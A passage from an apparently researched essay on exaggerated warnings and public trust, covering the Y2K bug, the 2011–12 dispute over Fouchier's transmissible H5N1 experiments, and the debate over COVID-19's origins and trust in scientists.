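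The evidence suggests that the Y2K threat was real but often exaggerated. Large banks, insurers and government payment systems had a fault that would have caused serious disruption if nobody had repaired it. Predictions of widespread failures in power stations and lifts were mostly false alarms, although nobody knew that until engineers had tested the equipment. A good part of the spending on small firms and minor systems was probably unnecessary, but the share is unknown because governments closed their Y2K offices without carrying out the audit that Quiggin wanted.

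### The preparedness paradox

Anyone who dismisses Y2K simply because little went wrong is falling for the preparedness paradox, since the repairs were meant to prevent failures. Many defenders of the repairs, including Loeb, cite this mistake to explain why people now laugh at the bug.

But pointing out the mistake doesn't show that the danger was real. Thorough repairs, like draining the lake on Mount Orrin, make a quiet outcome likely whether or not there was a danger, so a quiet outcome is little evidence for either view. Engineers tested lifts, for example, and nearly all of them ran normally on 1 January, but the tests don't explain this, because most lifts had never been in danger. Uenuma notes that doomsayers and naysayers could both claim the outcome had proved them right, and Quiggin complained that those who ran the repair programme could do the same.

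Places that made fewer repairs provide better evidence of whether the danger was serious. Suppose someone thinks, before January 1, 2000, that the danger is equally likely to be serious or trivial, and that a trivial danger would never cause major failures. The figures in the second column are invented.

| Repairs in the country | Chance of a quiet night if the danger is serious | Belief that the danger was serious, after a quiet night |
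|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 95% | 49% |
| Late and partial | 60% | 38% |
| None | 10% | 9% |

In the bottom row, for example, the belief falls to 0.05 / 0.55, or 9%, whereas a quiet night in a well-repaired country hardly changes it. This is why so much of the dispute concerns Italy, which Quiggin places near the bottom row and Koskinen nearer the middle. The Senate Special Committee admitted that outsiders had known little about how automated other countries were and had probably underestimated how much those countries repaired in the last two months of 1999.

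Ordinary people could have reasoned much the same way. In Gallup's poll of 28 December, 70% of Americans thought major problems were likely in other countries, while only 37% expected them at home. They then watched on television as one country after another entered the new year without visible trouble. Someone could conclude from this that the danger had been smaller than advertised without falling for the preparedness paradox. The 68% who told YouGov that the problem was exaggerated probably include some people who ignored the repairs and others who remembered that Italy had prepared less and still avoided serious trouble.

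### Whether Y2K made later warnings less credible

De Jager gives the clearest account of personal damage. People have told him that he was part of a hoax or a "con job", and he assumes this costs him some business. But he says that enough people who worked on Y2K know what he did to make up for the loss. If he is right, he lost credibility with people who think Y2K was a hoax but kept it with those who worked on the problem. He gives no figures, but he was still working as a speaker and writer.

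The institutions seem to have drawn little blame. Although most of YouGov's respondents thought the effort had wasted time and resources, more approved than disapproved of how companies and the government had handled it. Computer companies and banks were rated slightly better than politicians. Quiggin observed that nobody sued or blamed the organisations that had overspent. People can evidently believe that a warning was exaggerated without turning against those who acted on it, perhaps because they prefer too much caution to too little.

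It is harder to tell whether the memory of Y2K makes people doubt other warnings. The Conversation's writer asserts that climate change deniers and anti-vaccination activists often cite Y2K as evidence that experts can't be trusted, but gives no figures for how often they do so and no evidence that it persuades anyone. The hosts of the podcast You're Wrong About describe an argument in which one person says that Y2K was a hoax and so climate change may be one too, and another replies that Y2K shows what people can achieve when they take a warning seriously. Writers on AI risk also use Y2K in both ways. Like the ice-age articles of the 1970s, it has become a stock example, and people may choose whichever version suits the view they already hold.

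None of these sources measured whether hearing about Y2K changed people's trust in a later warning. A researcher could test this by telling one group that the bug was a hoax and another that programmers fixed it, then asking both how much they trust a warning about an unfamiliar danger. One candidate is the year 2038, when some older Unix systems will run out of room to count the seconds since 1970. The Senate Special Committee expected Y2K's notoriety to help with 2038, because the people who run computers would be less likely to be surprised by another date problem.

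## Bird flu experiments: when scientists first stress a danger and then play it down

Peter de Jager blamed the press for the wildest Y2K forecasts, although some of the exaggeration was his own. In February 2012, the Dutch virologist Ron Fouchier made a similar complaint about reports that his laboratory had created a bird flu virus capable of killing millions. His complaint is harder to accept, because several of the most alarming descriptions of the virus had come from him. He replaced them with reassuring ones after a US government board asked him to withhold part of his results.

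### Why virologists make a virus more transmissible

The H5N1 strain of bird flu has devastated poultry since 1997 but seldom infects people. *Restricted Data on Influenza H5N1 Virus Transmission* (Fouchier, Herfst and Osterhaus, 2012) reports that laboratories had confirmed 577 human cases, 340 of them fatal, by January 2012. Those patients rarely passed the virus on. Experts disagreed about whether it could evolve to spread through the air between people, as seasonal flu does, and so cause a pandemic.

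In a gain-of-function experiment, researchers try to answer that question before a virus gains the new ability in nature. They produce a virus with that ability in the laboratory and identify the genetic changes responsible. They usually test flu viruses on ferrets, which fall ill much as humans do. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who is sceptical of such work, explained the case for it in an interview with Yascha Mounk. The argument is that mutations arise constantly in nature, so scientists who know which ones matter may be able to predict a pandemic and prevent it. In 2006 a panel convened by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) called for experiments on how bird flu might start to spread between people. The NIH then funded Fouchier at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the universities of Wisconsin and Tokyo, as Scientific American's *Biosecurity Panel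 Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu* recounts.

Both teams said their results would help health officials spot dangerous strains in birds. More than a dozen flu experts told *Nature* that this was unlikely to happen soon, according to CIDRAP's *Virus in one controversial H5N1 study wasn't lethal* (2012). In the previous year, partial genetic sequences from only 160 H5N1 samples had been submitted worldwide, often months or years after collection. Critics weighed this uncertain benefit against the chance that the virus would escape or that somebody would copy it.

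### From a conference in Malta to a "doomsday virus"

Fouchier described his results at a flu conference in Malta on 12 September 2011. The conference newspaper quoted him as saying that the virus was "airborne and as efficiently transmitted as the seasonal virus", and that this was "very bad news, indeed". *New Scientist* reported that the virus had also killed the ferrets that caught it from neighbouring cages. No recording or transcript of the talk exists, so these reports are the best evidence of what he said. *Science versus Spin*, by the risk-communication consultant Peter Sandman (2012), presents them alongside Fouchier's later statements, with dates.

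In November Fouchier told a reporter from *Science* that he had made "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make". The reporter added that the virus could change world history if it ever got out. A few days later Erasmus posted questions and answers on its website, beginning with the claim that bird flu "spreads more easily among humans than previously thought". Nobody had tested the virus on humans. Sandman's colleague Jody Lanard checked the Dutch version, found that the mistake was not a translation error, and wrote to the press office and Fouchier to ask for a correction. She received no answer, and the sentence stayed up until about June 2012.

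Other scientists used equally strong language. D.A. Henderson, who had led the eradication of smallpox, said in *Science and Security Clash on Bird-Flu Papers* that the virus had "a potential for disaster that dwarfs all others".

Meanwhile the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a committee of outside experts that advises the US government, had been reading both teams' unpublished papers. On 20 December the government announced that the board wanted *Science* and *Nature* to print the conclusions but leave out details that would let others repeat the experiments, the board's first such request. The announcement, NIH's *Press Statement on the NSABB Review of H5N1 Research* (2011), was careful about the science. It described viruses that spread better among mammals, and said that H5N1 might gain this ability in mammals "including perhaps humans".

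Much of the press had already gone further. Knight Science Journalism, a site that reviews science reporting, collected headlines from late 2011. In two of them, the Russian broadcaster RT and the technology site Gizmodo said the virus could kill half of humanity.

That figure seems to come from the death rate among confirmed patients, 340 out of 577, or 59%. Applying it to the whole world assumes that the new virus would spread among people as it did among ferrets, infect nearly everyone, and kill as large a share of them as of the confirmed patients. But doctors mostly test people who are already very ill. If nine mild infections had gone unnoticed for every confirmed one, the death rate would be about 6%, a tenth as high but still terrible. *How a Genetically Engineered Super-Virus Spread*, an article carried by the Center for Genetics and Society, garbled even the basic figure. It stated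 that 168 of 169 patients in one outbreak had died, then gave the usual estimate of 50% to 60% in the next sentence.

Specialist publications also presented a result in ferrets as if it applied directly to humans. Scientific American's *A Man-Made Contagion* said the mutations let H5N1 spread readily "between humans without making it less deadly". Physics Today's *New York Times, Washington Post examine science's bird flu dilemma* (2012) called the strain "easily transmissible among humans" in an article about how newspapers were covering it.

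### The reassurances of early 2012

On 21 December, the day after the board's request became public, Fouchier said in an interview that the threat to biosecurity was "not as big as everybody thinks" (AFP, *Killer flu virus threat over-hyped*, 2011). At this stage he disputed only how easily somebody could copy the virus, saying it would take highly skilled people, a very large team and specialised facilities. He didn't correct the reports of dead ferrets. A month later he showed ABC News around his laboratory, and ABC's website reported that all 40 ferrets exposed to the virus through the air had died.

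Fouchier contradicted this at a public meeting in Washington on 29 February 2012. *Surprising Twist in Debate Over Lab-Made H5N1* (Cohen, 2012) reports that he said the virus did not kill ferrets "if they're sneezed on". Ferrets had died only when his team put very high doses into their lungs. He added that the virus did not yet spread like a seasonal or pandemic strain, the opposite of what the Malta newspaper had quoted him as saying. CIDRAP's *With new data, NSABB may revisit H5N1 studies* (2012) reports that he blamed the press for these "misperceptions". Anthony Fauci, whose NIH institute had funded both projects, said most of the experts at a closed meeting in Geneva two weeks earlier had also believed that all the infected ferrets died.

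The correction about the deaths was right, but some of the reassurance went beyond the evidence. Fouchier said that none of the seven ferrets infected through the air had become severely ill. If the true death rate were 35%, all seven would still survive about 5% of the time (0.65⁷ ≈ 0.05). Like the collider limits, the result is an upper bound that is easy to mistake for an estimate. It makes a death rate much above a third unlikely, but it doesn't show that the rate is close to zero.

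He also said that the virus, "if anything", spread poorly. But in the two tests Cohen describes, it spread to five of the six ferrets in neighbouring cages. It multiplied more slowly in them than seasonal flu does and reached lower levels, which supports a milder version of his claim. He also argued that past seasonal flu would protect most people from severe disease, because it had protected ferrets in an earlier experiment. Michael Osterholm, a public health researcher on the NSABB, replied that no data beyond that animal study supported this and that plenty of real cases contradicted it.

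### The reports compared with the published paper

*Science* published Fouchier's paper in June 2012, and Live Science's *Pandemic Potential?* summarised it. Earlier coverage had got some points wrong and others nearly right.

| Point | What many reports said | What the paper showed | Where the difference began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths among ferrets | The virus killed ferrets that caught it through the air | None of them died, though they lost their appetite and energy | Disputed between Fouchier and the press |
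| Spread among ferrets | As efficient as seasonal flu | Less efficient than the 2009 swine flu | Fouchier's words in Malta, as quoted |
| Spread among humans | Ready to spread easily | Not tested | The Erasmus website and the press |
| Mutations needed | Five | As few as five, and fewer than ten | Little distortion |
| Deaths after an escape | Up to half of humanity | No estimate | The press, by extending a rate for confirmed patients |
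| Ease of copying | A recipe for terrorists | Not measured | Disputed among experts |

How easily others could repeat the work was never settled. Arturo Casadevall, a microbiologist on the NSABB, thought it was too easy and didn't want "to put a recipe out there". Fouchier argued for publication on the grounds that the work was definitely not easy to repeat. Kawaoka also argued for publication, but he wrote that anyone could already make such a virus from published information, so withholding the details would achieve little.

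By March 2012 the board had split. According to NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), the majority judged that Fouchier's revised paper was "not immediately enabling" for someone who wanted to misuse it, and the minority disagreed. A newspaper that reported either opinion as settled would have distorted the evidence.

*Science* and *Nature* had published neither paper by then, so they could hardly have distorted the results. Only a few outsiders could read the manuscripts, and everyone else had to rely on what Fouchier told reporters. The board's request to withhold details prolonged that reliance. The request also covered Kawaoka's paper, but for over a month the board did not explain why a virus that killed no ferrets belonged in the same category as Fouchier's.

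### Whether Fouchier or the press was responsible

In December 2011 Vincent Racaniello, a virologist at Columbia University, wrote on Virology Blog that he couldn't fault journalists for lacking the background to interpret the experiments, but that scientists "should know better" than to declare the virus dangerous. A flu strain can be severe in ferrets and mild in people, as the 2009 swine flu was in some studies, and a virus that adapts to ferrets may become weaker in humans. Racaniello was right that much of the alarming language came from scientists. But he had no more human data than the scientists he criticised when he called it highly unlikely that any laboratory-modified virus could cause extensive human disease, though he conceded that nobody could guarantee this one wouldn't.

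Fouchier says that the press misquoted him. He told Racaniello in March 2012 that both his original manuscript and his Malta talk had made clear that ferrets infected through the air "only get sick". Two facts support him. Fauci said that the February clarifications were overwhelmingly about old data rather than new, and Fouchier told reporters in June that the methods and results in his paper had not changed during revision. But Michael Imperiale, a board member who had read the original manuscript, said that it had led the board to believe that infection through the air was also lethal. The public has never seen that manuscript, so outsiders can't check which account is right.

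An honest misunderstanding could explain the reports of dead ferrets. Huge doses of the virus killed ferrets, and the virus also spread through the air, so a listener could easily have concluded that it killed ferrets that caught it through the air. A misunderstanding doesn't explain the direct quotations about how efficiently the virus spread, or why Fouchier left the reports of dead ferrets uncorrected for more than five months while giving several interviews about the virus. Cohen asked him about the discrepancy over how well the virus spread and got no reply.

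Sandman suspects that Fouchier first wanted attention and then wanted calm when the attention threatened publication, but he admits that he is inferring these motives. Sandman's record shows that Fouchier reversed his message on four points: the human death rate, the likelihood of a catastrophic H5N1 pandemic, how easily the new virus spread and whether it killed ferrets. The reversal on the death rate is less clear than the others, because Fouchier and colleagues had specified "laboratory-confirmed" cases in their February article in *Science*, although the press release from Erasmus had said only that 60% of infected people died.

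Sandman's broader charge is that scientists on both sides used evidence to win the argument. He points to three unrelated technical questions: whether ferrets are a good guide to human flu, whether many mild human cases of H5N1 had gone unnoticed, and whether a flu strain that reappeared in 1977 had leaked from a laboratory. An expert's answer to one should not predict their answers to the others. Yet scientists who wanted the experiments published tended to say that ferrets were a poor guide, that mild cases were common and that the 1977 strain was not a leak, while their opponents tended to say the opposite. Sandman found hardly anyone with a mixture of answers. He reports an impression rather than a count, so the pattern may be weaker than he thought.

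Sandman (2013) returned to the subject in *More Spin than Science*, a talk to researchers. He judged that the defenders of the research had behaved worse, although he agreed with them that it should continue. He also held them to a stricter standard because he thought people forgive exaggerated warnings but not exaggerated reassurances, just as they forgive a smoke alarm that goes off without a fire but not one that stays silent during a fire.

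### Kawaoka's silence

While Fouchier put on a lab coat for the cameras, Kawaoka ignored requests for comment. Enserink observed in *Two rivals, two strategies* in January 2012 that many stories about the dispute didn't mention him. Kawaoka broke his silence later that month with a commentary in *Nature*, where he revealed that his virus was a hybrid of H5N1 and the 2009 swine flu. It had killed no ferrets, and existing vaccines and drugs worked against it. He never had to take back a frightening quotation, and the board eventually voted unanimously to publish his paper.

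The comparison between Fouchier and Kawaoka is a poor test of whether scientists with alarming results should avoid reporters, because Kawaoka's virus was milder, and the board's members gave this as their reason for treating his paper differently. The milder virus can't explain why the press ignored him before January, since until then reports had described the two studies as much the same. The press probably ignored him because of his silence or Fouchier's head start in Malta. But his silence also left readers with no way of learning that a bird flu virus could spread through the air between ferrets without killing them.

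### What governments and researchers did

On 20 January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 other flu researchers announced that they would stop such experiments for 60 days, but the pause lasted nearly a year. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Experimenting With Disaster, Part 3* attributes the pause to the severity of the backlash. The researchers said they wanted time to explain the benefits of their work. Sandman objected that they had planned to teach the public rather than listen to it.

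The NSABB met again at the end of March and recommended, by 12 votes to 6, publishing Fouchier's paper too. The NSABB (2012) explained that additional information had "changed the Board's risk/benefit calculation". This included the correction about the ferrets, but the board had also heard that export and freedom-of-information laws made it impractical to share the details only with approved scientists, so it had to choose between publishing everything and publishing nothing. David Relman, who voted against, said that he had seen no data to convince him that the mutant virus was less virulent than wild H5N1.

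During the same meeting, the government issued a policy that required its agencies to identify risky experiments when they funded them, rather than when a journal was about to print the results. Exaggerated coverage may have hastened the policy, but accurate coverage could well have led to it too. After Fouchier's February talk, Cohen and a colleague contacted seven members of the board, who all said the new information had not changed their initial view. They were worried by a true part of the story, that a dangerous bird virus could now spread through the air between mammals.

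The next restrictions followed accidents unrelated to Fouchier's experiments. In June 2014 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention disclosed that it might have exposed dozens of its staff to live anthrax. In July it admitted that one of its laboratories had accidentally contaminated a sample of a milder bird flu with H5N1 and sent it to another laboratory. The same month, workers found forgotten vials of smallpox virus in a storeroom on the NIH campus. Nobody fell ill. Hot Air (2014) reposted an opinion piece arguing that the flu transmission work was a greater worry than anthrax, because even a very safe laboratory has some risk of an accident.

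In October 2014 the White House paused new funding for experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible. It also asked researchers to halt existing work voluntarily (submission in NIH's *Gain of Function Deliberative Process Written Public Comments*, 2022). The pause ended in December 2017, when the health department began reviewing such proposals before funding them. Reviewers had to consider whether the likely benefits justified the risks and whether a safer experiment could answer the same question. By early 2019 they had approved new work by Kawaoka and Fouchier.

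The dispute over the origins of COVID-19 later reopened the argument. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* (2026) reported the latest restrictions. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) described fears that vague wording would make the rules less clear.

### Whether the public lost trust

The new rules don't show that the public stopped believing virologists. Both sides in the early 2012 dispute spoke of great public concern, so Sandman checked how often people had searched Google for H5N1. Searches peaked in October 2005, when bird flu was spreading across Europe, and then fell steeply. The dispute produced a rise he called barely detectable, and searches stayed well below their level even in the quiet years from 2007 to 2009. News coverage of H5N1 rose above its level of the previous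 few years, then fell below that level once the dispute died down.

Searches measure attention, not trust, and this count would miss people who typed "bird flu" or "doomsday virus". Still, people who never noticed the dispute can't have lost trust because of it. Sandman also told his audience that pandemic warnings were meeting more resistance. He said this was how scientists were "paying" for the bird flu alarm of 2005 and for failing to admit how mild the 2009 pandemic had been. That would be a cry-wolf effect, but he gave no measurements of it.

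There are signs that Fouchier lost credibility with people who followed the dispute closely, and the clearest are in *New York Times* editorials. In January 2012 the editorial board wrote that the research "should never have been undertaken" (quoted in MDedge's *N.Y. Times Slams Air-Borne H5N1 Research*). In March it noted in *The Truth About the Doomsday Virus?* that he was now saying the press had misconstrued his findings. By April, in *The Latest on the Doomsday Virus* (2012), it was less worried about the virus but still "appalled" at how officials had authorised the work. It said it had based its January alarm on Fouchier's own statements, called his new ones a "turnabout", and said it had wanted an independent body to decide between them. When the researchers resumed their experiments in 2013, the board wished it could be "as sanguine as they are" (quoted by KFF).

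National Geographic's *Flu Fighters* describes an explosive confrontation between scientists who feared a catastrophe and others who feared that exaggerated threats would cripple research. Several virologists and two members of the NSABB told Sandman privately that they were outraged at Fouchier, but they didn't say so in public, where the usual explanation was still that the media had misunderstood. Fouchier's later work was approved, which suggests that the reviewers still trusted his laboratory, though they could still have doubted his statements to the press.

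### An 80% death rate without its comparison

In October 2022 researchers at Boston University posted a paper about a hybrid COVID-19 virus. They had added the Omicron variant's spike protein to the original strain to find out which part of Omicron made it milder. The *Daily Mail* reported that the university had created a new strain with an "80% kill rate".

The hybrid killed 80% of the mice in the experiment, while the original strain killed 100% and Omicron killed none. The mice came from a breed engineered to be highly vulnerable to the virus, so these figures don't predict death rates in people. The original strain killed only about 1% of the people it infected.

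Boston University replied that the hybrid was less dangerous than the original strain. This was true in mice, where the hybrid killed 80% and the original killed 100%, but it was also the more flattering comparison, because the hybrid was far more lethal than Omicron, the variant then in circulation. The reply did not address critics' concern about combining a deadlier virus with Omicron's ability to evade immunity. The paper's abstract had compared the hybrid's 80% death rate with Omicron's mild infections and left out the original strain, so a journalist who read only the abstract would not have known that the original was deadlier.

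## COVID-19 origins: whether early dismissal of a laboratory source cost scientists trust

Boston University reassured the public about one experiment by choosing the milder comparison. In early 2020, some prominent scientists gave a much broader reassurance, that only conspiracy theorists linked COVID-19 to a laboratory, and many journalists reported the question as settled. It was unresolved then and still is, so the case is a good test of attenuation and of the common belief that attenuation made people trust scientists less.

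### Three ways a laboratory could be involved

Most virologists think the virus passed to people from a wild or farmed animal (zoonotic spillover). The phrase "lab leak" covers two alternatives. Researchers may have caught a natural virus they had collected from bats, or they may have altered a virus in an experiment and it may have escaped. People have also used the phrase for the claim that somebody built the virus as a weapon.

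Evidence against one laboratory-origin hypothesis may barely weaken the others. If the virus's genome shows no sign of engineering, that counts against the virus being a weapon, but less strongly against it having been altered, because some methods leave no obvious trace. It doesn't count at all against a natural virus having infected a laboratory worker, since that virus would also have a natural genome.

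### How a possible accident became a "debunked conspiracy theory"

Laboratory accidents were a familiar concern before 2020. Mara Hvistendahl recalled in *I Visited a Chinese Lab at the Center of a Biosafety Debate* (The Intercept, June 2021) that the first SARS virus had escaped from laboratories several times, at least twice from the same institute in Beijing. In 2017, *Nature* raised biosafety concerns in an article on the opening of a high-security laboratory at the Wuhan Institute of Virology. *Science* mentioned a possible leak early in the pandemic.

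In February 2020 a group of scientists published a statement in *The Lancet* condemning "conspiracy theories suggesting that COVID-19 does not have a natural origin". Read literally, this does not cover a natural virus that escaped from a laboratory, but readers could easily take it to cover every laboratory hypothesis. The zoologist Peter Daszak had organised the statement, which did not disclose that his organisation, EcoHealth Alliance, had passed US grant money to the Wuhan Institute of Virology.

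In March 2020, Kristian Andersen and four other scientists published "The proximal origin of SARS-CoV-2" in *Nature Medicine*. They used the virus's genome, which can help show whether a virus was engineered, to argue that nobody had deliberately engineered it. They also made the much wider claim that they did not believe "any type of laboratory-based scenario is plausible". Emails released in 2021 showed that Andersen had told Anthony Fauci at the end of January 2020 that some features of the virus might look engineered. Andersen says that further analysis changed his mind, which is a good reason, but the paper's readers were not told how recently he had had doubts.

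That spring President Trump blamed the Wuhan laboratory without citing evidence. According to The Intercept, some reporters then treated scientists as a neutral counterweight to Trump and repeated their claims uncritically. A Vox explainer meant to debunk the lab-leak theory quoted Daszak at length. Jacques van Helden, a French bioinformatics professor, suspected that some American scientists avoided the question because raising it would have looked like support for Trump.

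The early dismissal of a laboratory leak lost support in 2021. A team from the World Health Organization (WHO) visited Wuhan and judged a leak "extremely unlikely", after a restricted tour and with selected data. The same assessment, summarised in National Geographic's *We still don't know the origins of the coronavirus*, rated spillover through an intermediate animal "likely to very likely". Several groups of scientists wrote open letters asking for a fuller investigation. Marc Lipsitch and David Relman, both critics in the bird flu dispute, signed one. The WHO's own director-general said the leak needed more study. The *Washington Post* corrected a February 2020 article that had called the idea a debunked conspiracy theory, and Vox added a note that "scientific consensus has shifted".

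The note in Vox was also misleading. Scientists had become more willing to investigate a leak, but Hvistendahl found that they had not come to believe one had occurred. Meanwhile, some pundits had declared it settled that the virus came from a lab. In little more than a year, coverage had gone from playing down a leak to playing it up, although no direct evidence of one had appeared.

In 2023, the US Department of Energy concluded with "low confidence" that the virus had come from a laboratory. The virologist Angela Rasmussen complained to Michigan Public (2023) that many outlets were presenting this as conclusive new proof. Leaving "low confidence" out of a headline overstates the finding, just as leaving "at most" out of a reported limit on collider risk overstates the risk.

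"Gain-of-function" became a political term during the same period. In 2021 Senator Rand Paul accused Fauci of funding such research in Wuhan, and Fauci denied it. They were partly arguing about the definition. Federal rules at the time covered only work likely to produce a potential pandemic pathogen, which is much narrower than what scientists often mean by the term. Most viewers could not tell which definition either man was using.

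The argument has since become more bitter. The Washington Examiner's *Gabbard accuses Fauci of steering spy agencies away from lab leak theory* reported in June 2026 that Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, had released hundreds of pages of documents to support her accusation. In August, a Senate committee voted along party lines to hold Fauci in contempt of Congress after he invoked his right not to answer its questions, according to Axios' *We'll probably never know how COVID originated* (2026).

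### The evidence as it stood in 2026

The case for spillover rests mainly on the earliest known patients. In an early group of 41 hospital patients, 27 had been exposed to the Huanan seafood market in Wuhan, and cases from December 2019 clustered around the market even when the patients had no known link to it. The virologist Robert Garry told the US Senate that there was no such cluster near the Wuhan Institute of Virology, across the river (Garry (2024)). Critics object that doctors may have found cases near the market because they looked there. Garry replied that several hospitals had diagnosed patients independently, before anyone knew a new disease was spreading. A 2024 study in *Cell* also placed the virus and susceptible wild animals in the same part of the market.

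No one has found an infected animal there or identified the first human case. The molecular biologist Richard Ebright argued at the same Senate hearing that the outbreak's location points to a laboratory, because Wuhan held the world's largest collection of bat viruses related to SARS (Ebright (2024)).

Michael Worobey, an evolutionary biologist who worked on the market studies, has estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance of a coincidence in which the virus leaked from a laboratory but the first cluster appeared at the market. Michigan Public's *Animal spillover?* (2026) repeats the figure. The estimate depends on the early case records being reasonably complete, and even a small chance of a flaw in those records could easily outweigh 1 in 10,000, as Ord and colleagues argued about collider estimates.

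Official bodies have been more cautious. In June 2025, after three years of work, a WHO advisory group of 27 scientists concluded that the available evidence favoured spillover. But it said it could not settle the question without more data, and it had never been given much of what it needed to assess a leak. Members of the group later summarised their work in *Nature* (Venter, Manuguerra and colleagues, 2026, *COVID's origins*). Some US intelligence agencies lean towards an accidental leak, with low to moderate confidence.

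The White House's *Lab Leak* (2025) omits that uncertainty and presents a leak as the "true origins" of the disease. In *Pandemic Revisionism, Part One*, the blogger gidmk lists the page's arguments, including an unusual feature of the virus and reports of sick researchers in Wuhan in autumn 2019. gidmk calls the case for a laboratory-made virus "astonishingly weak".

Journalists often cite "most scientists" on this question, but for four years nobody had surveyed them properly. In *The Origin and Implications of the COVID-19 Pandemic*, Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues (2024) surveyed 168 experts from 47 countries for the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a US think tank. Nearly all were virologists or epidemiologists. They answered anonymously, and the survey left out countries such as China and Russia, where respondents might have feared reprisals. On average, they put the chance of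 a natural spillover at 77% (median 90%) and of a research accident at 21%. Half thought major gaps in knowledge remained. The survey did not distinguish between the escape of a natural virus and an altered one.

Medical Brief reports that some people on social media praised the survey as important, while others called it a "fake study". Simon Wain-Hobson, a virologist and long-standing critic of gain-of-function work, made more specific objections in *Specialist Opinion*. Only 15% of the experts invited took part. When the researchers asked respondents which studies on a list they knew, a third claimed to know one that the researchers had invented, which is a good reason to doubt how carefully some of them had followed the evidence.

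Wain-Hobson also mistook an average probability for a share of people when he wrote that 21% of the experts "bent in favour" of an accident and saw in them a silent minority. An expert who thinks spillover 79% likely gives an accident a 21% chance but does not favour it. Only 23 of the 168 experts (14%) put the chance of a natural origin below one half, and another nine put it at exactly one half.

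Good Judgment's *Superforecasting Covid Origins* (2024) reports that forecasters with strong records reached nearly the same figures as the expert survey: 74% for spillover, 25% for a research accident and 1% for anything else. The philosopher John Halstead commissioned the forecasts and also proposed the expert survey, but different people answered each. On these estimates, a leak is improbable but far from debunked.

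### What Americans came to believe

Public opinion shifted further towards a laboratory origin than expert opinion did. In March 2020, 43% of Americans thought the virus had most likely come about naturally and 29% that it was created in a laboratory, according to Pew Research Center's *Nearly three-in-ten Americans believe COVID-19 was made in a lab*. Most of the 29% thought somebody had developed it intentionally. Among Republicans, 37% chose a laboratory, compared with 21% of Democrats. In a Politico–Harvard poll in June 2021, 52% of Americans chose a laboratory leak in China and 28% an infected animal. Majorities of both Republicans (59%) and Democrats (52%) chose the leak. By early 2023, about two-thirds of Americans, including a small majority of Democrats, told YouGov that a laboratory origin was definitely or probably true.

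Part of this rise comes from a change in wording. In 2020, pollsters asked whether the virus was made in a laboratory, so somebody who suspected that a natural virus had escaped had no suitable answer. That person could choose "leak" in 2021 without having changed their mind. But the wording alone is unlikely to explain the rise among Democrats from 21% to 52%.

In March 2020, 29% of Americans already suspected a laboratory source. This was within weeks of the *Lancet* statement and before most of the press had taken a position, so the dismissal can't have created their suspicion.

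### What happened to trust in scientists

For years, Pew has also asked Americans how much confidence they have in scientists to act in the public's best interests. The figures below are for people who answered "a great deal" or "a fair amount".

| Group | April 2020 | October 2023 | October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 87% | 73% | 76% |
| Republicans and those leaning Republican | 85% | 61% | 66% |
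| Democrats and those leaning Democratic | 91% | 86% | 88% |

Confidence in scientists fell, mostly among Republicans, and then recovered slightly. Scientists were unusually popular in the first weeks of the pandemic, which makes the later drop look steeper.

*Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries* (2025) reports a survey of 71,922 people conducted between November 2022 and August 2023. Average trust was 3.62 on a scale from 1 to 5, and no country scored below the midpoint. The United States ranked twelfth, at 3.86. Respondents rated scientists highest on competence and lowest on openness to feedback, and 57% thought most scientists were honest. These results rule out a worldwide collapse of trust, but trust may have fallen from a higher level, since the survey took place only once, after the dispute over origins had peaked. Respondents also rated scientists in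 general, not virologists.

### Two accounts of the damage

Many virologists blame distrust of scientists on those who promoted the laboratory hypothesis. *The harms of promoting the lab leak hypothesis for SARS-CoV-2 origins* (2024), a review in the *Journal of Virology*, argues that media attention to the idea of an engineered virus, despite a lack of strong evidence, has fed an anti-science movement that endangers research and pandemic preparation. In *Covid conspiracies hamper our ability to prevent next pandemic* (2025), Holmes, Rambaut and two colleagues say that the idea of a researcher unknowingly starting the outbreak "defies logic" and distracts from the wildlife trade. All four co-wrote the "Proximal Origin" paper, so their own credibility is at stake. The virologist Felicia Goodrum told Michigan Public that the continuing focus on Fauci was meant "to sow distrust in science and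 scientists".

The rival account is that scientists lost trust by dismissing a reasonable question and failing to disclose their interests. The Intercept traces the problem back to the bird flu experiments of 2011. In 2013 Hvistendahl interviewed Chen Hualan, a Chinese flu researcher whose team had made H5N1 spread through the air between guinea pigs by swapping in a single gene from another flu virus. Robert May, a former president of the Royal Society, called the work "appallingly irresponsible". Four of the five virologists Hvistendahl consulted praised it warmly, but those four, who included Ron Fouchier and Yoshihiro Kawaoka, did similar research. Scientists had never settled whether their field could police itself, so when a pandemic began in a city with a major coronavirus laboratory, the public heard about laboratory safety from people with a stake in the answer.

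Polls allow a rough test of whether believing in a laboratory leak destroys trust in scientists. If it does, trust should have fallen among everyone who came to believe in one. The share of Democrats who chose a laboratory as the virus's origin more than doubled between 2020 and 2021, yet by 2023 Democrats' confidence in scientists had fallen by only 5 points.

The same figures fit poorly with the rival account. Hvistendahl wrote that it was Democrats who had believed the scientists' assurances in 2020. If people lose trust when they discover that a reassurance was overstated, Democrats should have lost the most. Yet Republicans, who had been more suspicious from the start, lost far more confidence. A defender of this account could reply that Republicans resented being called conspiracy theorists, and that Democrats forgave scientists because they saw Trump as the alternative. Either reply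 may be true, but both attribute the difference mostly to party loyalty.

Party loyalty and pandemic restrictions are the obvious alternative explanations for distrust of scientists. *Follow the scientists?* (2021) uses surveys conducted in New Hampshire in March and July 2020, well before the press revised its coverage of a possible laboratory leak. In those surveys, 31% of respondents agreed that scientists "adjust their findings to get the answers they want". Of those who strongly agreed, only 14% wanted the government to put controlling the virus ahead of reopening the economy, compared with 95% of those who strongly disagreed. Belief that scientists adjust their findings was also strongly correlated with party (0.72). The surveys can't show whether distrust led people to oppose restrictions or the other way round, but a large minority doubted scientists before it could have learned of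 any mistake about the virus's origin.

### What happened when researchers varied the story

For *Framing the Origins of COVID-19*, Bolsen, Palm and Kingsland (2020) recruited 1,071 Americans online in spring 2020 and randomly split them into four groups. One group read an article saying the virus had jumped from animals to humans, another read that it came from a Chinese laboratory, a third read both views, and a control group read nothing.

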